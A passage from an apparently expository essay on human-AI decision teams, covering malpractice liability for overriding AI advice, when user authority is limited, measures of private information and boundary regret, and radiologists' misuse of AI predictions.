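| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose and harm, the doctor's rating was 0.42 points lower if the AI had recommended a different dose. Giving the nonstandard dose lowered the rating by another 0.29. A doctor who rejects standard advice because she knows something unusual about her patient therefore loses points for both. The 248 German doctors in the study, who resemble the experts German courts appoint, also rated the nonstandard dose about three-quarters of a point more harshly when the AI had advised against it.

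The penalty did not appear when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose. Participants judged accepting and rejecting that advice about equally reasonable, because a doctor who rejected it was still giving standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the law leaves doctors more discretion in such cases. The American results replicate an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

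Hospitals and courts may be able to reduce the penalty. In the brain-bleed case where the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results are wrong cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bettelheim reports that information about the AI's errors helped the radiologists' defense more generally. In a later experiment with 282 people, nearly 75% thought a radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. She reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. However, a second reading takes time that radiologists may not have.

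The American Medical Association has asked for laws that protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Such a law could discourage overrides even more if it covered only doctors who followed a faulty recommendation. Following the AI would carry less legal risk, while a doctor who rejected its advice and turned out to be wrong would be as liable as before.

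All of these experiments used imaginary cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. The radiologists in those cases also read the same scan as the AI. The results therefore don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who had written down a specific fact the AI lacked and explained why it mattered.

### Limits on the user's authority

A user's approval shows only that an action is good for her. If it is worth +10 to her and −30 to her neighbor, she may rationally allow it, and an AI that treated her answer as final would do more harm than good. A driver may choose to risk a flooded road when he is alone, but not with other people's children in the back seat. Mill's principle does not protect choices that harm others, and OpenAI's Model Spec also instructs models to respect firm safety boundaries whatever the user wants.

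Many users of AI, such as judges, hotline workers and nurses, make decisions about other people's lives, so they can't defend overriding the model by appealing to a right to run their own affairs. They may still have authority because of their office and because they must answer for the result, but that authority comes with rules, such as the legal limits on what bail judges may consider.

The argument from goals is also weaker when the user acts for someone else. A nurse may know that a patient dreads hospital, or she may be guessing from what most patients say. Her error rate in the off-switch game is then how often she is wrong about the patient's wishes, which could be high. An assistant that needs to know how the patient weighs a longer life against pain should ask the patient if it can.

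A choice can't settle a question of fact. A patient is entitled to refuse an operation, but her refusal doesn't make her tumor benign or change how long she would live without treatment.

An assistant that carries out a user's choice should still tell her its forecast, because people who are mistaken about the facts may choose something they don't want. Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

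In the off-switch game, a good warning lowers the user's error rate. If the rate falls from 30% to 10%, the value of asking her rises from 3 to 5. So if a patient refuses an operation because she thinks it kills half the people who have it, and the true figure is 2%, the assistant should tell her. If she still refuses, the assistant should help her plan for life without the operation.

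## How often private information changes the right decision

Most arguments about who should decide depend on how much people know, though a patient's right to refuse an operation does not. If people seldom know anything that would change the best decision, a hospital loses little by limiting their overrides of the model and gains little by asking them for information. The more often they do know something that would change it, the more decisions the hospital gets wrong by ignoring them.

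### What predicted complementarity in past experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found an average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations across 370 results from 106 experiments. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the researchers looked for features of the experiments that predicted gains.

| Experiments in which | Number of results | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
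|---|---|---|
| The person did better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| The AI did better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| The task was to create something | 34 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The task was to make a decision | 336 | −0.27 |
| The AI explained its answer | 142 | −0.25 |
| The AI gave no explanation | 228 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recorded about a dozen features of each experiment, including the year, the type of data and whether participants were experts, but not whether the person had information the AI lacked. Their study therefore cannot show whether private information is the main source of complementarity.

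The strongest predictor was whether the person or the AI did better alone, which private information might partly explain. A person can outperform an AI because she knows more about the case or because she is more skilled, as people were with the bird images.

The standard of success also depends on who performs better alone. When the person does, the team only has to beat her performance, so any help she gets from the AI counts as complementarity. In a separate analysis of those results, the AI improved people's performance by 0.39. When the AI was better alone, it improved people's performance by more, 0.73, but these experiments count as failures because people still fell 0.53 short of the AI. The pattern mainly shows that it is harder for a team to beat a strong AI than to beat an unaided person.

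The difference between creating and deciding may have more to do with what people know. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document often requires knowledge or insight that only the person has, as well as routine text that an AI can supply. This is a hypothesis about 34 results, and the average gain across them could be due to chance.

### Cases a model can't tell apart

Researchers can test for private information more directly by comparing cases with identical model inputs. In the earlier example, a hospital's model gave 100 patients the same 20% risk of returning. If all 100 also have the same inputs, and the patients the nurse worries about return more often than the others, she must be using information outside those inputs.

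Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates the risk from nine inputs, such as whether the patient has liver disease. The researchers sorted the patients into 669 groups with identical inputs and checked whether, within each group, the patients doctors admitted were more likely to suffer a serious complication than those they didn't. On average they were, which suggests that the doctors were using information the formula lacked.

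The average group had only about four patients, too few to show which kinds of patient benefited from a doctor's judgment, so the researchers also grouped patients by total score. Doctors' decisions still predicted complications at most scores, including those just above and below 2, the recommended threshold for admission. Extra information is most likely to change the decision for patients near that threshold.

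Some of what the doctors knew may have been elsewhere in the patients' records, where a model with more inputs could have used it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the selective-labels problem may also arise here. If a hospital learns of complications more reliably in patients it admits, admissions will seem to predict complications even if the doctors know nothing extra.

Exact matches are rarer still with X-rays, since no two images are the same. The team's earlier paper, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), proposed comparing cases that are merely similar. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give a more general definition. They first choose a class of models that someone could realistically use. A group of cases S is then indistinguishable to that class if, for every model f in it,

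|Cov( f(X), Y ), within S| ≤ α

X is the model's inputs, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The cases in a group can have different inputs, as long as no model in the class can predict much about which of them will turn out badly.

For the bleeding patients, the researchers chose models that use at most three yes-or-no questions, which reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. Doctors' judgments added information that no model of this kind could supply. With so few groups, a hospital can decide for each one whether to ask a doctor or rely on the score.

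The same approach yields a way to use human judgment selectively. Within each group, the method fits a line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment. If her judgment says nothing about the outcome in some group, the line is flat and the prediction ignores her. Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group,

error using the expert + 4 × Cov(Y, expert's judgment)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α

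where each error is a mean squared error. Suppose the nurse marks the 20 patients in her hundred who have nobody to fetch medicine, and 12 of them return. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the theorem guarantees that using her marks will reduce the squared error by at least 0.026. The actual reduction is 0.04, from 0.16 to 0.12.

In a test on X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that algorithms were often more accurate than doctors on average, but doctors' judgments could still improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. Their method can identify those patients in advance, so a hospital could ask for a doctor's opinion on them and leave the rest to the algorithm.

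That 30% doesn't measure how often doctors have private facts. An expert can pass this test by having information outside the model's inputs or by interpreting those inputs in a way that no model in the chosen class can. If the class contains only very simple models, she may need little more than ordinary skill to pass. Comparing patients with identical inputs rules out the second explanation, but researchers can seldom find enough such patients.

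### Knowledge that leaves the decision unchanged

A person's private information may not change the right decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) make this objection to the tests by Alur and colleagues in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. For example, when the nurse's fact multiplied the odds of returning by only 1.5, it was worth nothing to the hospital, even though a test with enough patients would still show that she knows something the model doesn't.

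Shah and colleagues propose measuring boundary regret, which is how much a decision-maker would lose by sticking with the model's choice after hearing from the person:

BR(x, h) = V(b) − r(a) · b

Here x stands for the model's inputs, h for what the person reports, and b for the set of probabilities given both. V(b) is the expected value of the best action under b. The action the model alone would have chosen is a, and the last term is its expected value under b.

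A home visit costs $300 and saves $1,000 if the patient would otherwise have returned. If the nurse's fact multiplies the odds by 6, the 20 patients who have nobody face a 60% risk, so visiting them is worth $600 − $300 = $300 each on average. The model alone would have recommended no visit, so the boundary regret for each of these patients is $300. The risk for the other 80 falls to 10%, and not visiting is still the best choice, so their regret is zero. The average over all 100 patients is $60.

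That is also the value of the nurse's information per patient, and Shah and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the two are always equal. The proof relies on new information leaving probabilities unchanged on average, even though it raises some and lowers others. Sticking with the model's choice is therefore worth the same on average with or without the information, so any gain must come from cases where the information makes a different action better.

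The researchers then measured boundary regret on chest X-rays. They used 500 images, an AI classifier and five radiologists, each of whom had judged whether each image showed each of five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each pair, the condition counted as present in an image if at least three of the other four radiologists had reported it. They kept the images, the classifier and the radiologists' answers the same, and changed only the rewards for correct decisions.

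| Reward scheme | Probability of disease needed to act | Correlation between better prediction and boundary regret | Pairs with any boundary regret | Strong disagreements with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of correct answer count equally | 50% | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| Finding disease counts five times as much | 17% | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| Clearing a healthy patient counts five times as much | 83% | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

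Strong disagreements are the tenth of cases in which the model gave the radiologist's answer the lowest probability. When clearing healthy patients mattered most, an average of 97.4% of these disagreements had no decision value. The model rarely gave a probability near the 83% decision threshold, and a radiologist's opinion was seldom enough to move a case past it. For example, if the model puts the chance of disease at 20% and the radiologist's finding raises it to 70%, the decision stays the same because 70% is still below the threshold.

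Shah and colleagues included this scheme to test what happens when few cases fall near the threshold, so the 97.4% is not an estimate of how often radiologists' knowledge is useless in practice. The scheme might suit a dangerous treatment for a mild disease. In screening, where missing a disease is usually the worse mistake, the second scheme is more realistic, and under it about 72% of strong disagreements had some decision value.

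The experiment also provides little evidence about facts from outside the image, because the radiologists and the AI judged the same X-rays. A patient's clinical history did improve radiologists' predictions in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Other radiologists' opinions determined which answers counted as correct, so any mistakes that radiologists tend to share would make each one look more informative than she was.

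Boundary regret is still useful for deciding which cases a person should review. Suppose radiologists have time to check only 20 of every 100 X-rays, and both kinds of correct answer count equally. Shah and colleagues found that choosing the cases with the highest expected boundary regret produced about 16 more correct decisions per 100 than having no review. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold produced about 14 more. The gain was only 9 when they chose the cases where the radiologist seemed likely to improve the prediction most, compared with 8 when they chose at random.

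Before a hospital can choose cases this way, it has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. The researchers selected 20% of cases for review twice, first treating all mistakes as equally bad and then treating a missed disease as five times as bad. The two selections had no cases in common. The hospital also needs accurate probabilities. When the researchers distorted the model's estimates in one simulation, the method assigned a positive value to the person's information in about half of the cases where it had none.

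The test by Alur and colleagues is still informative when the available actions might change. Suppose the hospital could also phone patients, and a call is worthwhile above a 25% risk. Patients with nobody to fetch medicine have a 27% risk and the others have an 18% risk, so the nurse could now use this weaker fact to decide whom to call, even though it was useless for deciding on visits. Boundary regret is calculated for a fixed list of actions.

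In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by adding one party's information to the other's, as Shah and colleagues do. If an organization has not settled its goals and it is unclear how serious each kind of mistake is, they repeat the calculation for every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Both methods give an upper limit on what a real team could gain, since real people may use the information badly.

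None of these studies shows how often private information changes the right decision in ordinary work. To find out, a hospital would need to compare patients whose model inputs are identical, know what happened to them, and decide how serious each kind of mistake is. The evidence from emergency rooms comes closest, because doctors' judgments were informative near the actual admission threshold.

### When people and the AI have the same information

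Private information would matter less if people could complement an AI just as well without it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions from nine sources to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered general and specialist knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The people were assigned no private information.

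One study left out 300 questions that were too easy for the AI and tested combinations of human and AI answers on 952 of the rest. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to choose could therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%.

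The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried chose between the AI's answer and the people's according to how confident each was. It reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's confidence was a poor guide because the AI was often about as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones.

Such a rule has little room for error. The accuracy figures imply that people were wrong and the AI right on about 28% of questions, so there were three chances to spoil a correct answer for every chance to fix a wrong one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out the probabilities involved in such choices. If the team keeps any answer on which the person and the AI agree, their definitions imply that it beats the AI only when

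P(person right, AI wrong, team right) > P(person wrong, AI right, team wrong)

The left side is the share of cases in which the team rightly follows the person, and the right side is the share in which it wrongly does. Campagner and colleagues also write Meehl's broken-leg condition in this form. It requires only that the person and the AI each sometimes catch the other's errors. The team can't beat the AI unless the person can catch some of the AI's errors, but this ability doesn't guarantee that the team will do better.

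Xu and colleagues also tried to help people on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. People answered 28.4% correctly without help and 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, slightly better than the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly from questions the AI had answered correctly, and people did not improve significantly on those it had answered wrongly.

These results suggest that people without private information can add little to an AI that is much more accurate than they are, though the results don't apply to every such task. All the participants were lay people, and experts might have caught more errors on the scientific questions. On one set of questions about deception, people did slightly better than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%) and were good at noticing attempts to manipulate someone. GPT-5-mini is no longer among the strongest models, and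 a better one would probably leave fewer errors for lay people to catch.

The 8.9% doesn't measure how often a nurse knows something decisive about her patient. Her advantage comes from facts the model never received, so it won't shrink just because the model gets better at reasoning. But it could become less useful if the model's predictions become more confident. When Shah and colleagues repeated their analysis with highly accurate classifiers of everyday photographs, about 95% of strong disagreements had no decision value under any of the three reward schemes. The classifiers assigned such high probabilities to their answers that a person's contrary opinion seldom justified a different decision.

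### Whether complementarity is the right standard

A team can achieve complementarity and still perform poorly. If a person is right 30% of the time and an AI 35%, a team that is right 40% of the time achieves complementarity even though it is usually wrong. A team that is right 99% of the time does not achieve it if the AI alone is right 99.5% of the time. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) includes this among four criticisms of complementarity as a standard for judging teams.

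They also object that complementarity lacks a clear theoretical basis, that nobody can observe it until the outcomes are known, and that it ignores the size of the improvement and the resources required to achieve it. A nurse deciding whether to visit a patient today can't check whether she and the model are achieving complementarity. A team that avoids one extra error in a thousand counts as a success even if each decision takes an hour longer.

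The criticism about cost applies less to boundary regret because it measures the value of the improvement, and a hospital can subtract the cost of the nurse's time from that value. The hospital can also estimate boundary regret before asking her, but only if it has past cases with known outcomes.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early draft of the 2024 meta-analysis argued that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare failures, so a team might be worth having even if it is no better on average. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 scans, two of them fatal. A radiologist corrects those two but introduces five harmless errors. The team saves two lives, even though it makes 23 errors and is less accurate than the AI alone.

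This objection is to counting all errors equally, and researchers can answer it without giving up complementarity. If they weighted each error by the harm it does, the team with the radiologist would clearly beat the AI. In their reply, Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and recommended developing measures that account for how serious different errors are. They also suggested comparing the team with the person alone, but that comparison also uses an average, which can hide rare disasters.

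Ferrario and colleagues propose keeping complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable, which is what a patient needs to know before accepting a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI. Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, because a doctor who always followed an AI that made no mistakes would be reliable without outperforming it. It is not sufficient either, because a team may do well on average but badly for some group of patients, or lose its advantage when the software changes. If a hospital updates its model to include whether each patient has someone to fetch medicine, the nurse's record of improving on the old model is weak evidence that she will improve on the new one.

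## Whether people use what they know after seeing the model's answer

A nurse may know something that should change a decision and still decide badly after seeing the model's answer. She might follow the answer and ignore what she knows, or treat it as independent support for a conclusion she drew from the same evidence. Good's theorem shows that free advice cannot make a person's expected result worse if the person uses it correctly. Researchers can test how people actually use advice by showing them a model's answer in some cases and withholding it in others.

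### Radiologists with and without AI advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied both the AI's advice and the radiologists' private information. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

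A patient's history can resolve ambiguity in a medical image. A cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, blood from a cancer becomes more likely. Developers have trouble training an AI on such histories because privacy law requires someone to review the text by hand.

For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several conditions and said whether to treat or follow up. Most of them assessed 60 patients, 15 under each arrangement. Another 68 radiologists assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the AI changed each radiologist's answers.

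Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.85. A formula that combined the AI's predictions with radiologists' unaided assessments reached 0.88, so the radiologists' assessments added information that the AI's predictions lacked.

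Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it, even though the radiologists paid attention to them. Seeing the predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%.

The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when the AI gave a probability in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, and harmed those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. An ideal reasoner would not have done worse in any of these groups.

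The benefit of clinical history is less certain than it looks, because the specialists whose judgments defined the correct answer had seen the history too. If a misleading note led both the specialists and a participant to the same wrong diagnosis, reading it would make the participant look more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they defined the correct answer in other ways, such as by the other participants' assessments, but all of these definitions depend on radiologists' opinions.

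### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients return within a month, and its model puts one patient's risk at 20% because she has been admitted several times this year. Her nurse knows about those admissions and also knows that the patient has nobody to fetch her medicine. Taking everything into account, the nurse puts the risk at 50%. That estimate already includes all of the model's evidence, so seeing the model's 20% should not change it.

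A nurse who neglects the correlation treats the model's 20% as new evidence. The model's evidence raises the risk from 10% (odds of 1/9) to 20% (odds of 1/4), which multiplies the odds by 2.25. She multiplies her own odds of 1 by 2.25 and gets a risk of 69%, which is 19 percentage points too high because she has counted the admissions twice.

If the nurse had based her 50% only on a visit to the patient's home, without knowing about the admissions, 69% would be the right answer. So she needs to know what the model's estimate is based on and how much of that she has already taken into account.

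Agarwal and colleagues tested for this error by estimating how radiologists revise their probabilities. They assumed that

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(AI's multiplier) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and use a multiplier that reflects only what the AI adds to her own evidence. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, and a version of the equation that assumed this fitted their answers far better than versions that allowed for overlap. They also gave the AI too little weight, with b estimated at 0.26, compared with 0.88 for d.

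These two errors partly offset each other. With the radiologists' weights, the nurse in the example would raise her estimate from 50% to 55%, which is wrong but much closer to the correct figure than 69%. A hospital that taught its staff to trust the AI more, without teaching them to allow for shared evidence, could make estimates worse in cases like this.

Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make anyone's decisions worse. A radiologist who does this moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes her decision, the decision improves. Ignoring the overlap between her information and the AI's is more dangerous because she may move her estimate in the wrong direction.

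Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 50%. The AI usually gives about 50% to scans that look this way to her. If it gives this scan 20%, it has probably detected something reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. But if she compares the 20% only with the 10% base rate, she will raise it.

For the 68 radiologists who read the same patients twice, Agarwal and colleagues compared the correct adjustment with one that ignored the overlap, and sorted the assessments by the result.

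| Adjustment that ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Effect of AI advice on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but larger than it should be | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Errors are in percentage points of probability. Weighted by their shares of assessments, the effects add up to an increase of about 0.2 points, so large gains in a quarter of the assessments canceled smaller losses in the rest. The researchers couldn't directly observe how much the radiologists' evidence overlapped with the AI's, so they sorted the assessments using a statistical estimate of the overlap.

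AI advice improved average accuracy for 48% of the radiologists, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

### Who should read which X-ray

If advice harms so many assessments, a hospital might do better to withhold it from some radiologists or leave some cases to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best allocation for one finding, cloudy patches on the lung. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, the median ratio implied by the radiologists' own decisions.

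If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51%. They should work without the AI in most of these, which fits the separate roles that Rajpurkar, one of the study's authors, proposed. At that point the hospital's mistakes would cost less than if radiologists read every case, and the hospital would save about $4.90 per patient.

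The allocation would be very different if radiologists used the advice perfectly. If a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, they would work with the AI on 79% of cases and leave the other 21% to it. The case for having radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on radiologists' errors in using the advice, which training or better software might reduce.

The hospital would also decide who reads each case based only on the AI's prediction, so it would leave a case with a confident prediction to the AI even if the patient's history should overturn that prediction.

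A hospital could also preserve the radiologist's knowledge by asking for her assessment before she sees the AI's. A formula could then combine the two, so she wouldn't have to judge how much they overlap. The formula that reached an AUC of 0.88 used assessments that radiologists had made with the clinical history but without the AI. The hospital would still pay for a radiologist's time on every case, and the formula might do slightly worse on new patients than on those the researchers used to fit it. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that radiologists might exaggerate their reports if they knew a formula would adjust them.

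### How much overlap a person can tolerate

Amin and colleagues work out when a person who neglects correlation would be better off without the AI. They imagine that the person and the AI each average a number of equally reliable clues, some of which they share. More clues give an estimate more precision, which is the inverse of its variance. If *p* is the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *h* is the precision of the person's evidence, *a* is the precision of the AI's, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, then

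average squared error with the AI = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The 1/T term would be the whole error if the person and the AI shared no clues, and the other term is the extra error from the clues they share. The person alone would have an error of 1/(p + h), and the AI alone 1/(p + a).

The table applies the formula to a person whose own evidence is as precise as the information everyone starts with. It shows whose error is smallest as the AI's precision increases, with that precision given as a multiple of the person's.

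| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Two-thirds | Up to 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.11 | Above 1.11 |
| 85% | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

If the person has fewer than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI improves her answers, because more of its information is new to her than familiar. A weak AI makes her answers worse if she has more than half, though a better one may still help. With an overlap of two-thirds, complementarity is possible only if the AI is between 0.67 and 1.11 times as precise as she is, and with an overlap of 85% it is impossible.

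Private information doesn't protect a person from this error. The overlap measures how much of the AI's evidence she has, and she may have all of it as well as much that the AI lacks. The nurse who put the risk at 50% was in this position, so the model's advice contained no evidence that was new to her and could only mislead her.

The exact thresholds probably don't apply to radiologists. Amin and colleagues assume that people give the AI the full weight its accuracy would justify if its evidence were independent of theirs, but the radiologists gave it about a quarter of that. Researchers also haven't yet measured how much the AI's evidence overlaps with people's own in real workplaces. Still, the theory explains how a more accurate AI can fail to help its users, since it may just have become better at reading evidence they already had.

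Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. For example, a hospital could build a tool that reports only how the patient's pharmacy records, which nurses don't see, change the risk. If the tool allowed for what nurses already know, a nurse could multiply her own odds by the tool's figure without counting any evidence twice. But nurses know different things, so a tool designed for someone who has read the patient's file would mislead someone who hasn't.

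### Whether advice crowds out private information

Counting the AI's evidence twice is a different mistake from ignoring one's own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that radiologists as a group stopped using clinical history once they had the AI's predictions. The history reduced error by about as much with the AI as without it, and the difference between the two reductions was too small to distinguish from zero.

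*Does AI Crowd Out Context*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, also describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history moved radiologists toward a fully informed benchmark, especially in the cases where it had the greatest measured value. When radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the history moved them further from the benchmark in those same cases.

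Even an ideal reasoner would gain less from the history once she had the AI. Suppose the image and the history start out equally informative, so each should get half the weight. If the AI makes the image evidence 1.5 times as informative, the history's share should fall to 40%. The INSEAD researchers estimate that the value radiologists got from the history fell about 2.6 times as much as ideal reasoning would justify. If the same ratio applied in the example, the history's share would fall to 24%.

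The loss appeared among all but the most skilled groups of radiologists, and in both clear and ambiguous cases, so a hospital probably couldn't prevent it just by withholding the AI's advice from one type of case. The radiologists engaged less with the history and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's, but they remained active and didn't seem to be making less effort.

This can be consistent with the result of Agarwal and colleagues, because a loss concentrated in a few cases may barely change the average. Suppose that without the AI, history improves assessments by 5 points for 10 patients and by 0.5 points for another 90, an average improvement of 0.95 points. With the AI, history makes assessments 2 points worse for the 10 patients and 1 point better for the 90, so the average improvement is 0.7 points. A study could easily miss that difference of 0.25 points, even though history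 now worsens assessments for the patients where it had helped most.

The finding that radiologists give the AI too little weight is also compatible with the INSEAD result, because a radiologist who relies mainly on her own reading of the image may neglect both the AI's prediction and the patient's history.

A reversal like this can also be partly a statistical artifact. If researchers select the cases where history seemed most valuable, they will include some where the radiologists who had it were just lucky. Other radiologists reading those cases would tend to look worse by comparison, with or without an AI. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of readings to select the cases and another to measure the effect.

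It is unclear whether the INSEAD researchers collected new data. Their design closely matches that of Agarwal and colleagues, whose data other researchers have reanalyzed, and INSEAD's summary does not identify the dataset. If the data are the same, the INSEAD paper is a closer look at one experiment and not independent confirmation of its results.

### Giving the advice the same weight every time

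People can also misuse private information by following a fixed habit. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants averaged their own forecasts with an algorithm's whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked.

A sales planner shows why no constant weight works well. Suppose her software forecasts sales perfectly except in the one week in five that has a local festival, when sales are 60 units higher or lower than it predicts. She knows exactly how each festival will affect sales, but she misreads the past figures, so her own forecast is typically off by 60 units every week. If she gives her own forecast a weight of *w*, then

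average squared error = 60² × [ 0.2 × (1 − w)² + w² ]

The (1 − w)² term comes from the festivals that the software misses, and the w² term comes from her misreading of past sales. If she ignores her own forecast, the typical error is 27 units. If she weights the two forecasts equally, it rises to 33, so her knowledge of the festivals has made the result worse. The best constant weight on her forecast, one-sixth, reduces the error only to 24. But if she accepts the software's forecast in ordinary weeks and adjusts it for each festival, she makes no error.

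Private information may be just as uneven in value for radiologists and nurses who work with AI. A patient's history may add nothing to most X-rays but determine the diagnosis in a few. Someone who always gives the history moderate weight will adjust most assessments unnecessarily and adjust too little in the few cases where the history matters.

Constant weighting and correlation neglect need different remedies, because the planner has to notice when she has private information, while the nurse who has read about the admissions has to notice when the model has no information that she lacks. Telling people what information the model uses might help with both.

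### Telling people what the model lacks

In a later experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people made smaller errors once they knew which variables the algorithm used. This suggests that many people want to use their knowledge sensibly but don't know which part of it the algorithm lacks. In interviews described by Holstein and colleagues, staff at a child-welfare hotline said they were also unsure what information their risk-scoring tool had and wanted the software to help them understand this.

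But Agarwal and colleagues had also told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of its predictions and answered comprehension questions, and they still double-counted the evidence they shared with the AI. A radiologist can learn from a list of inputs that the AI hasn't seen the patient's history, but not how much of what she noticed in the X-ray is already reflected in the AI's prediction. Such a list is probably most useful when the private information is a separate item, like a festival, that a person can add to the model's answer.

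In their house-price experiment, Holstein and colleagues found that reminders of facts the model lacked did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The constant reminders highlighted those facts in yellow beside every house and included a suggestion to consider them.

| Reminder | Average improvement on the model's error |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

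The constant reminders did change how people reached their estimates. Participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale tended to distrust the model and work from their own reading of the facts. One who got the single reminder wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because the model lacked information. With constant reminders, these experienced participants relied more on combining the model's estimate with the facts it lacked. One said they assumed the model had priced a house using average values for the missing facts, and then adjusted for the real ones.

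Accuracy didn't improve, even though this is close to the ideal way to use such a model. Holstein and colleagues point out that every group had already learned during practice which missing facts mattered. With only eight facts to look at, participants could learn this without help. Reminders might help more when a doctor has hundreds of entries in a patient's file and rarely hears how the case turned out.

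A reminder can also encourage people to use a fact simply because the model lacks it. During practice, both kinds of reminder led less experienced participants to make more use of the type of heating, which added almost nothing to the information the model had. They had stopped by the test, presumably because they had seen from the true prices that it didn't help. People who get no feedback might continue.

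A better notice would also state how much the missing fact usually matters. For example, a hospital could tell its nurses that the model has no data on whether a patient has help at home, and that patients without help return to the hospital about twice as often as others with the same score. A nurse could then adjust by roughly the right amount. The hospital can only provide such a figure for facts it has recorded for enough past patients, and it could often add those facts to the model's inputs instead.

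### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might correct these habits by watching what happens to their patients. They see outcomes that an AI did not have when it made its predictions, and if those outcomes keep contradicting the AI's predictions, the doctors have private information about how far to trust it.

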